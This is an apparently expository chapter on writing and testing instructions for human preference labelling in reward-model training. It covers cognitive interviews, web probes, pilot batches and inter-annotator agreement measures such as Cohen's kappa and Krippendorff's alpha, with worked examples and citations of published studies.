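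*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from Thomson Reuters, describes a routine based on the eight types. A language model drafts the guideline from the task definition, the possible labels and the known edge cases. A person revises it, because the team does not trust a model alone to catch faults such as ethical oversights and unconscious bias. A model then checks the revision for remaining faults. The company uses this routine to write guidelines for experts, whose labels are used to check AI judges. It reports no comparison with guidelines written without the routine. It still has the experts label a trial batch and discuss it, since some disagreements appear only when people apply the rules.

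A developer can also test the instructions by having a model label some items with them and checking where its labels differ from the intended ones. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) did this with guidelines for marking disease names in medical abstracts. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.36 without the guidelines and 0.46 with them. The score rose to 0.50 after a model revised the guidelines in light of the errors, and to 0.58 after a human expert revised them. However, a revision that improves the overall score can make results much worse on a rare category. On phrases that name several diseases at once, the score fell from 0.42 with the original guidelines to 0.07 with the expert's version.

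Many of GPT-4o's errors came from conventions that the human labellers had learned in training. For instance, it often skipped the word "tumour", which is marked as a disease in the reference labels. Kim and colleagues argue that a guideline is incomplete if labellers need training to apply it correctly, and that the missing knowledge should be written into it.

A follow-up suggests that automatic revision adds little once a good guideline exists. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested three newer models on three medical datasets. On the disease dataset from the earlier study, adding the human guidelines raised F1 by 0.23 to 0.27. The models then revised the guidelines using their own errors on ten documents, which typically raised F1 by only another 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 other documents. In the example the researchers examined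 closely, the first new rule cut one kind of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but the revisions also caused new false alarms. Both studies relied on existing correct labels, which a developer with a new preference rule would first have to create by personally labeling some pairs.

When there are no correct labels, checking where several models disagree seems an easy way to choose difficult items for the interviews and the pilot batch. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with people who had doctorates in the relevant subjects. The experts agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60 per cent of the time where the models disagreed. However, each set of texts had only two or three experts, and they were classifying texts, not comparing answers.

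A model's response to the instructions doesn't show how a person will read them. The model receives the whole text with every item, including definitions that a person would have to click to see. It isn't working against a timer or for a pay rate, and long words don't slow it down. Its training data probably included "helpful, honest and harmless" many times in writing about AI, so it may give the words their specialist meaning when a new labeller would not. Its errors are also hard to interpret, because it may misapply a convention that every labeller picks up on the first day. A fault that a model finds is worth checking, but a clean result is weak evidence that people will understand the text.

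### Faults that remain in the draft

Suppose the developer acts on the review, adds definitions of the three words to the screen, and rewrites the draft:

> Choose the more helpful answer, unless it is less honest or more harmful than the other. If both are good, prefer the shorter. If you see no difference, mark "no difference".

This version has a ranking and a new option for ties, but that option conflicts with the old rule about length. A labeller with two equally good answers could either pick the shorter one or mark "no difference". A careful second review might catch this conflict.

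Other problems arise outside the written instructions, so reviewing the text won't reveal them. In HelpSteer3, labellers from one company mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from another, who handled the non-English items, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their labellers differently, although the items may also have differed in difficulty.

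The rule "if both are good, prefer the shorter" is ambiguous, but checks on wording would miss this because every word is short and familiar. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer recommends blotting the stain and using cold water with mild detergent. The other gives the same advice and warns that hot water can shrink wool and bleach can damage it. The developer meant "if both are equally good" and would choose the second answer because the warning is useful. A labeller may take the rule to mean "if both are good enough" and choose the first. If most labellers read it that way, they will agree with each other, and the reward model will learn to prefer short answers to more useful ones.

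## Interviewing labellers as they compare answers

In a cognitive interview, a labeller compares two answers under the draft instructions and then explains the choice. This is more likely than a desk review to expose the two readings of "if both are good, prefer the shorter". Conrad, a survey methodologist, gives an example from a survey interview of how ambiguous a plain word can be. Asked about having more than one job, a respondent said they babysat for two families and asked whether that counted as one job or two. "Job" is as ordinary a word as "good", and someone writing the question at a desk may not think of this case.

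*Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) describes a version of this for a labelling task. Before paying crowdworkers to mark up privacy policies, the researchers had seven people narrate the task aloud on a usability-testing service. Each person took less than 15 minutes, and the researchers changed the instructions that confused people. They compared the exercise to cognitive interviewing.

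The closest published work to interviewing preference labellers seems to be a study of how they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen, so that 300 labellers had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and recorded the mouse's path across 1,000 pairs. In 54 per cent of trials, labellers went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers. After each choice they picked a reason from a short list, such as "more helpful" or "more concise", but this doesn't show what "helpful" means to them.

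### Whom to interview and which pairs to show

*Cognitive Pretesting* (Lenzner, Neuert and Otto, 2016), a guideline from the German social science institute GESIS, recommends choosing participants who resemble the eventual respondents, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. It says a random sample is unnecessary because the aim is to find problems, not to estimate how common they are. For labellers, the quotas should probably cover whatever might change how a person reads the instructions, such as their employer, their first language and how long they have done this work.

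Workforces also differ in how much practice each person gets. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), 189 people labelled the MultiPref dataset, averaging 225 items each, while roughly 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2, at about 75 each. In a workforce like HelpSteer2's, a larger share of the labels comes from people who are still learning the rules, so more of the interviews should be with newcomers. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, cite a finding that more educated people give more useful accounts of their thinking, but choosing the most articulate labellers may leave out the people most likely to have trouble with the wording.

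The pairs matter as much as the people, because a misreading only shows when a pair gives it something to affect. For the invented draft, the developer might include:

- the two answers about red wine on a wool jumper, where the longer one adds a useful warning
- a short, complete answer and a longer one that only adds padding
- two nearly identical answers, where the labeller could pick the shorter or mark "no difference"
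- a very helpful answer with a small error and a less helpful one without errors
- two bad answers

Lenzner and colleagues advise keeping each interview to 90 minutes at most, which is enough time to test 20 to 25 survey questions. Pairs of answers take longer, since those in the mouse-tracking study averaged 356 words including the prompt, so an interviewer can probably test eight to ten pairs in that time.

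The interviewer should ask no questions during the first few comparisons. In *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which tested a questionnaire about chance discoveries online, interviewers first watched people use a familiar platform, such as Instagram. This made the reasoning behind their later answers easier to follow. A labeller can likewise start with two or three pairs on the usual screen, with the usual timer running. The interviewer will see whether they open the definitions and whether they read both answers to the end. Labellers are unlikely to report either accurately.

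### Fear of assessment and habits from earlier projects

Labellers have good reason to suspect that an interview is a test. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, screened labellers on 25 qualification examples and then compared each person's choices with GPT-4's while they worked. A labeller used to such checks may recite the official definition of "helpful" rather than admit that they never read it. It should help if the interviewer has no say over who gets work, explains that the interview is testing the instructions, pays the usual rate and keeps the interview out of the labeller's performance record.

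Labellers also need to know who will hear the recording. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), participants gave written consent before the interview. The interviewer then described the study, invited questions and asked for spoken consent before switching on the recorder. A labeller may also have promised another client not to discuss its project. The interviewer can still ask "What do you usually look at first?" without asking whose rules they learned that from.

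Those earlier rules may have been quite different. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, whereas DeepMind asked whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. In *AlpacaFarm*, labellers read a list of things to consider and then a reminder to ultimately follow their own preference. Someone who learned the job on that project could take the rules in the invented draft as suggestions and keep choosing the answers they like.

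### When to use thinking aloud and when to probe

In the think-aloud technique, the labeller says whatever goes through their mind while choosing. Lenzner and colleagues suggest asking people to mention even things that seem unimportant. The interviewer can ask probing questions after each choice or at the end.

Thinking aloud works less well for preferences than for step-by-step reasoning. Conrad and Blair (2004), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, explain that people can report thoughts that pass through working memory one step at a time, as when a chess player plans a series of moves, but are worse at explaining a preference or answering "why" questions. Talking can also change the judgement they are describing. *EmpathiSEr* (2025), which used cognitive interviews to test questionnaires on empathy in software engineering, warns that the method yields little when people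 answer automatically.

Thinking aloud should therefore work better when labellers apply a developer's rules than when they give their own taste. Labellers who check honesty, then harm, then length can describe those steps, but those who simply like one answer more may have nothing to report, and may make up a reason if the interviewer insists. Blair and Conrad also expect thinking aloud to be better at finding memory problems, and specific probes to be better at finding misunderstood words. Since labellers have the text in front of them, probes suit most pairs better. One or two of the harder pairs, where the rules conflict, are good candidates for thinking aloud.

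This script has two probes for each of the four response steps. The interviewer would not ask all eight about every pair.

| Step | Probes | What the answers might reveal about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What did 'helpful' mean to you here?" "How would you put the instructions in your own words?" | Different meanings of "helpful", or a forgotten rule |
| Retrieval | "Which parts of the two answers did you use?" "Which rules, if any, did you have in mind?" | A labeller never reached the warning at the end, or relied on another project's rules |
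| Judgement | "How did you get from there to your choice?" "What would have made you choose differently?" | How much dishonesty outweighs how much help |
| Mapping onto the options | "How did you decide which button to press?" "How sure are you, and why?" | Uncertainty between the shorter answer and "no difference" |

The order of the questions matters because once the interviewer has asked what "helpful" means, the labeller will pay more attention to the word in every later pair. It seems safer to ask the general questions after each choice and save most questions about particular words for the end. The interviewer can then go back to two or three pairs so that the labeller doesn't have to define anything in the abstract. Lenzner and colleagues recommend a written script but leave interviewers free to add questions. They also caution that a clumsy paraphrase doesn't prove that somebody misunderstood.

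Suppose the definition on the screen is "A helpful answer gives the user what they need", and three labellers compare the answers about the wool jumper. The first picks the longer one because, to him, a helpful answer leaves nothing important out. The second picks the shorter one because, to her, a helpful answer gets to the point before the stain dries. Both readings fit the definition. The third thinks the longer answer is more helpful, but he picks the shorter one because both are good and the instructions favour the shorter answer in that case.

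The second and third labellers both chose the shorter answer, but for different reasons, so the developer has to fix a different sentence in the instructions for each. For the second labeller, the developer needs to mention completeness in the definition of "helpful", and for the third, add the condition "if both are equally good". The labels alone show only one vote for the longer answer and two for the shorter.

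How the interviewer handles a misreading depends on the aim. *The Serendiptionnaire* distinguishes descriptive interviewing, which documents how people interpret a question, from reparative interviewing, which also moves their interpretation towards the intended one. A developer who wants everyone to apply one standard will eventually need reparative interviewing. But an interviewer who corrects a labeller after the second pair won't learn how that labeller would have read the other six without correction, so corrections should wait until the end.

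Lenzner and colleagues recommend recording each interview on video, or at least audio, and listing each participant's answers, spontaneous remarks and replies to probes, along with the interviewer's comments. For labelling, it makes sense to add the pair being compared, the version of the instructions, the time taken and a screen recording.

### How many interviews a team needs

Survey researchers typically conduct between five and 30 interviews per round, and Lenzner and colleagues mention about 20 as a common compromise. Blair and Conrad worked out what such numbers can achieve. Let p be the share of interviews in which a problem occurs, d the chance that the interviewer or analyst notices it when it does, and n the number of interviews. One interview reveals the problem with probability d × p and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − dp. All n interviews fail with probability (1 − dp)ⁿ,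 so the chance of seeing the problem at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ

If a misreading occurs in one interview in ten (p = 0.10) and the team notices it 70 per cent of the time (d = 0.7), then dp is 0.07 and five interviews have a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of revealing it. Fifteen interviews raise the chance to 66 per cent, and the common compromise of 20 raises it to 77 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, solving the formula for n gives log(0.1) / log(0.93), or 31.7, so the team needs 32 interviews.

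Common problems appear much sooner. If half of all labellers misread a rule, five interviews have an 88 per cent chance of revealing the problem at the same d. This helps with labelling because the errors that remain after averaging are the ones many labellers share.

However, p depends on the pairs as well as the people. Suppose half of all labellers would misread the length rule, but the rule applies to only one pair in 50. An interview with ten randomly chosen pairs has only an 18 per cent chance of including such a pair, so p falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the chance of discovering the problem in five interviews falls from 88 to 28 per cent. Adding one such pair to every interview restores the chance to 88 per cent and is far cheaper than conducting more interviews.

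The formula also requires a random sample and independent interviews. An interviewer who hears about a problem on Monday may listen for it on Tuesday and neglect others, and each additional interview then adds less than the formula implies. Nobody knows p or d beforehand, either. Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires*, instead calculate how common a problem could still be if no participant has run into it. After ten participants without a problem, the upper limit of their 90 per cent confidence interval is 26 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent after 20 participants and 10 per cent after 30, the number they recommend by default. These calculations assume that interviewers notice every problem that occurs.

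Blair and Conrad then used real interviews to test how many problems small samples uncover. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each one. Ten interviewers conducted nine interviews each, and coders found 210 different problems in the 90 recordings. The researchers then repeatedly drew random sets of interviews from this pool and counted the problems each set would have revealed.

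| Interviews | Problems found, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47 of 210 (22 per cent) |
| 10 | About a third |
| 15 | 94 of 210 (45 per cent) |
| 20 | About half |
| 50 | About 80 per cent |

Small samples were better at revealing the problems that experts had rated as affecting answers most, but they still missed some. Even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of those serious problems had less than a 50% chance of appearing.

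The simulation may make small samples look somewhat worse than they are. The 210 problems include everything the coders marked, and some may have been false alarms. A false alarm from a single interview would count as a rare problem, which small samples usually miss. Sixty damaged questions can also produce many more problems than a three-sentence draft of labelling instructions, though a long instruction document might come close.

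Interviewing labellers in small rounds is probably better than interviewing them all at once. Blair and Conrad describe a design in which each round guides the next. If newcomers among the first six labellers struggle with the length rule, the second round can include more newcomers and more pairs where that rule applies.

### Written probes instead of interviews

Web probing replaces the interviewer with a text box. The participant answers a question, clicks to the next page and types a reply to a follow-up question (a probe), such as what a particular term meant to them. Labellers already work on a screen, so a platform could easily add a probe after an occasional pair of answers.

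In *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, Lenzner and Neuert (2017) compared web probing with face-to-face interviews, using four questions about national identity and citizenship with 508 web participants and 20 interviewees. The two methods revealed nearly the same problems and led to the same revisions to all four questions. For example, both led the researchers to replace "acts of civil disobedience" with "acts of nonviolent protest".

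The two methods differed more on how common the problems were. In the interviews, 30 per cent of people found "civil disobedience" unfamiliar or unclear, compared with 5 per cent on the web. Lenzner and Neuert suspect that interviewees volunteered their doubts before the interviewer asked, whereas web participants only answered the probe. In 14 per cent of cases, web participants skipped the probe, wrote something too short or unintelligible to use, or copied a definition from the internet. An earlier study by Meitinger and Behr, cited by Lenzner and Neuert, also found considerable overlap between the two methods, though interviewees revealed more errors on average.

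The identical revisions are weaker evidence than they seem because the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers and wrote both sets of revisions, so what they learned from one could have influenced how they treated the other. The savings come mainly from staff time. Payments to participants totalled €2,540 for the web group (€5 each) and €600 for the interviewees (€30 each), although the web questionnaire also served several other studies.

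Written probes can reach more labellers than interviews can. If 100 labellers answer one and 14 per cent of the replies are useless, 86 remain. Even if a typed reply reveals a misreading only half the time (d = 0.5), the formula gives an 89 per cent chance of catching one that affects 5 per cent of labellers. Interviews with d = 0.7 would need 62 people to do as well. It might be sensible to use a few interviews to learn which words cause trouble, then a written probe on those words to estimate how many labellers misread them. However, a labeller who pastes the pair into a chatbot can paste the probe in too.

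Some projects already ask labellers to justify their choices in writing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted these reasons by topic. It classified 90.1 per cent as mentioning qualities close to those in the guidelines, 5.9 per cent as mentioning style, and 1.4 per cent as mentioning sycophantic qualities, such as similarity to the prompt. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance worked. It may have, but labellers who know someone will read their reasons are also likely to give the ones the guidelines call for. "More helpful because it is more complete" could describe how someone chose, or how they thought they should have chosen. Interviewers can ask open questions about what labellers mean, which are harder to answer by repeating the guidelines.

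### False alarms, missed problems and analysts who disagree

Interviewers can lead people to report a problem by asking about it. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested this in interviews about a health survey. They randomly assigned people to leading or open probes and analysed 67 of the interviews. One survey question was about judging people by their own actions and not their family's. The leading probe was "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?", which suggested a reading the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. The open probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

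People who heard leading probes accepted the unlikely reading outright 38.6 per cent of the time, while those who heard open probes volunteered it 9.6 per cent of the time. The figures were 45.2 and 22.8 per cent when they included people who mentioned it alongside another reading. With leading probes, people without a bachelor's degree accepted it more often than graduates (53 against 31 per cent). An interviewer who asks "Did you take 'helpful' to mean brief?" can therefore expect some labellers to say yes even though they didn't interpret it that way. Labellers who worry about keeping the job may be even more inclined to agree.

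Even open probes can mislead if the interviewer asks too many. Conrad and Blair compared four experienced interviewers, who used their normal methods, with four junior ones, who could probe only when a respondent showed signs of trouble. For instance, after a long pause they might say "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" The experienced group probed 4.2 times as often and reported 1.5 times as many problems. But when coders listened to the same recordings, they agreed less with the experienced interviewers about whether a problem had occurred (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.38 for the junior group). Because the groups differed in experience as well as technique, the restriction on probing may not explain the whole gap.

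Agreement was poor in both groups. For every 1,000 times an interviewer asked a question, at least one of the four coders identified about 420 problems, at least two identified 90 of them, and all four identified only four. A single analyst's list of problems is therefore an unreliable basis for rewriting instructions. In *Cognitive Interviewing*, Conrad summarises a more encouraging 2009 study with Blair. Judges again disagreed about individual remarks, but they reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair. A labelling team could have two people analyse the recordings separately and then compare which rules each would fix first.

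Interviewers who probe labellers only after signs of trouble can miss misread instructions. Blair and Conrad point out that people who don't understand a question tend to get stuck, which an interviewer can see, while people who misunderstand it answer with confidence. The labeller who took "both are good" to mean "both are good enough" didn't hesitate, so an interviewer waiting for a pause would have missed his mistake. The safer compromise is to ask everyone a few open questions about the most important words, and to add others only when a labeller's behaviour calls for them.

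Comparison tasks also let the interviewer test a labeller's explanation with another pair, which most survey questions don't allow. If a labeller says that "helpful" means brief, the next pair could contain a short answer that leaves out something essential and a longer one that includes it. If she still picks the short one, her explanation was probably right. If she picks the longer one, brevity was at most part of what she meant, and the team should find out more before changing the definition.

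## Running a pilot batch and measuring agreement

A few interviews can reveal that labellers misread a rule, but not how often this affects their labels. To measure that, the developer needs a pilot batch, a limited number of pairs that labellers judge under their normal working conditions. *Practical Considerations in Sample Size Selection for Behavior Coding Pretests*, a paper from the US Census Bureau, notes that survey experts' recommendations for the size of a pilot vary widely. It quotes one from 1983 that 20 to 50 cases are usually enough to discover a questionnaire's major flaws.

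A random pilot batch of 50 pairs may be enough to find common problems. If a problem arises on one pair in 20, the batch has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one example. But 50 pairs are too few to measure agreement well. If labellers agree on about 73 per cent of them, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way. With 200 pairs, it falls to about 6.

### Random pairs and hard pairs

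The developer should draw most of the pilot at random from the pairs awaiting labels, because only a random sample shows how common a problem will be in the full collection. But a rule that applies to one pair in 50 will come up only about four times in a random sample of 200, so the pilot also needs some pairs chosen because they are hard. The developer should report results for the hard pairs separately, since including them would make agreement look worse than it will be in normal work.

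One way to find hard pairs is to have several language models label a large pool and pick the pairs on which they disagree, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the text classification study described earlier, experts disagreed more often on the texts where models disagreed. For preferences, however, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found almost no overlap between the pairs on which people strongly disagreed and those on which models did (a score below 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets). Asking the models directly which pairs were hard worked no better.

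The largest models tested had only eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current ones. Model disagreement also shouldn't be the only way to choose hard pairs, because models that all misread a rule the same way will agree. The developer can choose the rest by hand, using the rules that confused people in the interviews.

This is how an invented pilot with ten labellers might look:

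| Part of the pilot | Pairs | Labels | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 200, with two labels each | 400 | How often labellers agree |
| Hard pairs | 20, with five labels each | 100 | Rules that are unclear |
| Repeats in the same positions | 3 per labeller | 30 | Unstable judgements |
| Repeats with the answers swapped | 3 per labeller | 30 | A habit of favouring one side |
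| Two identical answers | 2 per labeller | 20 | Inattention |

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate agreement, and the remaining budget is better spent on more pairs than on a third label. Extra labels are more useful for hard pairs, because when two labellers disagree, you can't tell whether other people would split evenly or nearly all side with one of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large public preference dataset with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled, which is enough to tell a close split from a single dissenter.

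The hypothetical pilot requires 58 labels from each person. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five people compared pieces of serial drama, and their 480 judgements took 39.9 hours, or about five minutes each. At that pace, each labeller in the pilot would need just under five hours. Some tasks take much longer. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, experts assessed work from their own occupations, and a first assessment took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 in wages. At that rate, 580 assessments would cost about $50,000. A team with that kind of task will probably have to run a smaller pilot and accept a wider margin of error.

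### What to record on the pilot screen

An "unsure" button is worth including in the pilot even if the final screen won't have one, because the developer wants to find the pairs that labellers flag. Labellers may not use it much. Hardly anyone chose "don't know" in the experiment mentioned earlier, and Eckman and colleagues add that offering the option did not change the overall distribution of labels. By contrast, 20 per cent of the labels that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected were "no preference". Perhaps people are more willing to call two answers equal than to admit that they can't judge them. Either way, a low count of "unsure" labels doesn't show that the instructions are clear.

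A comment box helps the developer work out later what caused each disagreement. *DramaGrow* required a main reason for every choice and a quotation from the text to support it. Requiring both is probably too much for full collection, but a pilot is small enough to allow it.

The system should also record how long each labeller spends on each pair. Somebody who chooses between two long answers within ten seconds can't have read them, and a pair that slows everyone down may involve an unclear rule. Survey platforms sometimes warn respondents who answer too fast. According to Eckman and colleagues, these warnings work and don't make people quit. But if the full collection won't use them, the pilot shouldn't either, or its results will look better than the later ones.

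### Repeated pairs and swapped answers

Showing labellers the same pair twice measures how often they contradict themselves. When people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs again after three days, they preferred the same answer in 74 per cent of cases where they had first called it "much better" and in 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their model only on the "much better" judgements. But those percentages come from 46 and 29 comparisons respectively, so the gap could well be chance.

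In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two answers were, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. If a rating changes, this design can't show whether the labeller was inconsistent or the order affected them. A developer who repeats some pairs in the original order and others in reverse can compare how often ratings change in each case. The study also included pairs of identical answers, which test only whether labellers are paying attention, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were the maximum of 5.

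Position effects are hard to identify without swapping the order of the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of cases and the first in 36.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that people may have favoured whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, labellers preferred the first answer, by 43 to 37 per cent. They had also rated each answer on its own, and the first answers scored slightly higher, so those answers were probably better. Randomising which answer appears on the left for each labeller, as *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) did with 350 pairs, prevents most of this confusion between position and quality.

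Repeated questions should not count twice in the final figures. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used five repeated questions to check each rater's consistency, then randomly deleted one copy of each before comparing raters with each other.

### Order effects

Labellers judge an item partly by comparison with the ones before it. One labeller for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. Beck and colleagues found preliminary signs of a similar effect in 2022, when a very hateful tweet seemed to make later ones look less hateful. In their 2024 experiment, mentioned earlier, labellers flagged fewer tweets as the session went on. Either boredom or practice might explain that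 decline.

The order of questions about a single item can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 figures from Beck and colleagues. Labellers marked 40.0 per cent of tweets as offensive when the questions about offensive language and hate speech were on the same screen, and 33.8 per cent under one of the question orders tested.

Raters in all of these studies judged single texts. Preference labels may be less sensitive to order because each pair provides its own comparison, but a labeller who has just seen five long-winded answers could still be less patient with the sixth.

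Eckman and colleagues recommend showing the items to each labeller in a different random order. Order can still affect the labels, but no single order influences everyone in the same way. Randomising can lower agreement, since two labellers reach the same pair after seeing different ones, and the Estonian researchers suspect that this explains some of the disagreements in their data. A fixed order might produce higher agreement but worse data, because labellers would share errors that would otherwise be random.

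### Single ratings and comparisons

A pilot can also test whether labellers should compare answers or score each one separately. Developers usually assume that comparisons produce more reliable labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early data. Each student rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers or marked "no preference". Two students judged each pair.

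The two students agreed 59 per cent of the time when they compared answers directly, and 54 per cent of the time when the researchers worked out preferences from their separate ratings. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings. On a looser measure, which also counted pairs where either student had no preference, agreement was higher for ratings (86 per cent) than for comparisons (81 per cent).

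More surprisingly, the preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60 per cent of the time, so changing the format altered the label about as often as changing the person. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't in the other. A pilot should therefore use the same format as the full collection, since you can't tell from single ratings which comparisons will be difficult.

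Those students worked from deliberately vague instructions that never defined "quality", and clearer instructions might favour one format. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found an advantage for comparisons in expert judgements of aesthetics. The correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The share of ratings that each person placed at either extreme of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Dsouza and Kovatchev subtracted one of a student's ratings from the other, which cancels a general tendency to score high or low. That may be why ratings did nearly as well as comparisons in their experiment.

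### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. Some matches would happen by chance, and the other two common measures are designed to correct for this.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the proportion of items on which two labellers would agree if each chose labels at random, but in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers.

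Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed share of disagreements, and De is the share expected from randomly shuffling all the labels among the pairs. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. Alpha and weighted kappa can also treat a disagreement between "much better" and "slightly better" as smaller than a disagreement about which response is better.

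Suppose the two labels match on 146 of the 200 random pairs in the hypothetical pilot, or 73 per cent, and every label is either A or B. The table shows two ways this could happen. Each labeller chooses A 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent of the time in the second.

| | Even split | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 73 | 133 |
| Both chose B | 73 | 13 |
| They disagreed | 54 | 54 |
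| Percent agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.16 |

For the lopsided split, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.16. Kappa falls because two raters who each choose A 80% of the time will usually match even without reading the answers.

In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of rewritten situations and agreed on 199, yet kappa was exactly zero. One of them must have given the same label every time and the other all but once, so chance alone would produce 99.5 per cent agreement. On another question, they agreed 99.25 per cent of the time and kappa was 0.985, because they used both labels about equally often. A kappa of zero can therefore mean either that labellers guessed or that they gave almost every item the same label.

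If the pilot puts each answer on the left or right at random, labellers will choose the two sides about equally often. Chance agreement is then close to 50 per cent, and kappa is about twice the percent agreement minus one. But if the developer codes the same choices as "longer" and "shorter", and labellers mostly choose the longer answer, kappa falls even though percent agreement stays the same. So it's best to report percent agreement and how often labellers chose each option alongside any chance-corrected figure.

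Researchers don't agree on what counts as a good agreement score. *Autoregressive Mosaics* reports an alpha of 0.60 and notes that this is below 0.667, the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, call their own alpha of 0.585 decent. When labellers choose between two answers and pick each equally often overall, an alpha of 0.667 corresponds to 83 per cent agreement, which is more than preference labellers usually achieve.

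### Agreement in preference datasets

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, from 2024, shows how much published agreement figures depend on which data researchers remove first. Three to five people labelled most pairs on a six-step scale, and the weighted kappa of their raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those labels were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843, and also removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

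If three of five people prefer one answer and two prefer the other, this filtering procedure can keep the three labels and discard the two, making an almost even split look unanimous. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for the 2025 follow-up dataset after similar filtering. Such figures measure agreement in the cleaned dataset, so they are not a suitable target for a pilot, which is meant to find the disagreements that filtering would remove.

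Recent figures without that kind of filtering are lower. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The rate was almost the same in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, where at least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The experts were unanimous on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. The researchers had removed weak reports beforehand, which made the choices harder.

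In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social intelligence, three labellers chose among four options for each item. All three agreed on 39 per cent of items and two of them on another 53 per cent, so pairs of labellers agreed about 57 per cent of the time on average. The researchers call this high consistency, but they compare it with random guessing, a weak baseline that would produce full agreement on only 6 per cent of items.

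| Source | Judgement | Two labellers match | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SocialArena* | Four options | 57% | Not given |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A, B or no preference | 59% | 0.40 |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | Not given |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Two research reports | 71% | 0.43 |
| *DramaGrow* | A, B or hard to distinguish | 76–78% | 0.56 |

The match rates for *SocialArena* and *DramaGrow* are calculated from their published counts. The tasks differ too much to rank these rates, since more options and harder pairs both reduce agreement. The invented pilot's 73 per cent would be ordinary for preference labels, but its instructions could still be unclear, because the instructions behind the published figures may have been unclear too.

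### From agreement to an error rate

Under some strong assumptions, agreement also implies an error rate. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each labeller picks the wrong one with the same probability, e, independently of the other. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 0.73, √(2A − 1) is about 0.68 and e is about 0.16. Each labeller would be wrong on about one pair in six, and both would be wrong on about five of the 200 pairs. With a margin of 6 points, agreement could be anywhere from 67 to 79 per cent, which gives an error rate between 21 and 12 per cent. That margin covers only the chance variation in which pairs were sampled, and ten different labellers might produce a different figure.

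The estimate is too high if the developer wanted people's own preferences, because the formula counts every difference of taste as somebody's mistake.

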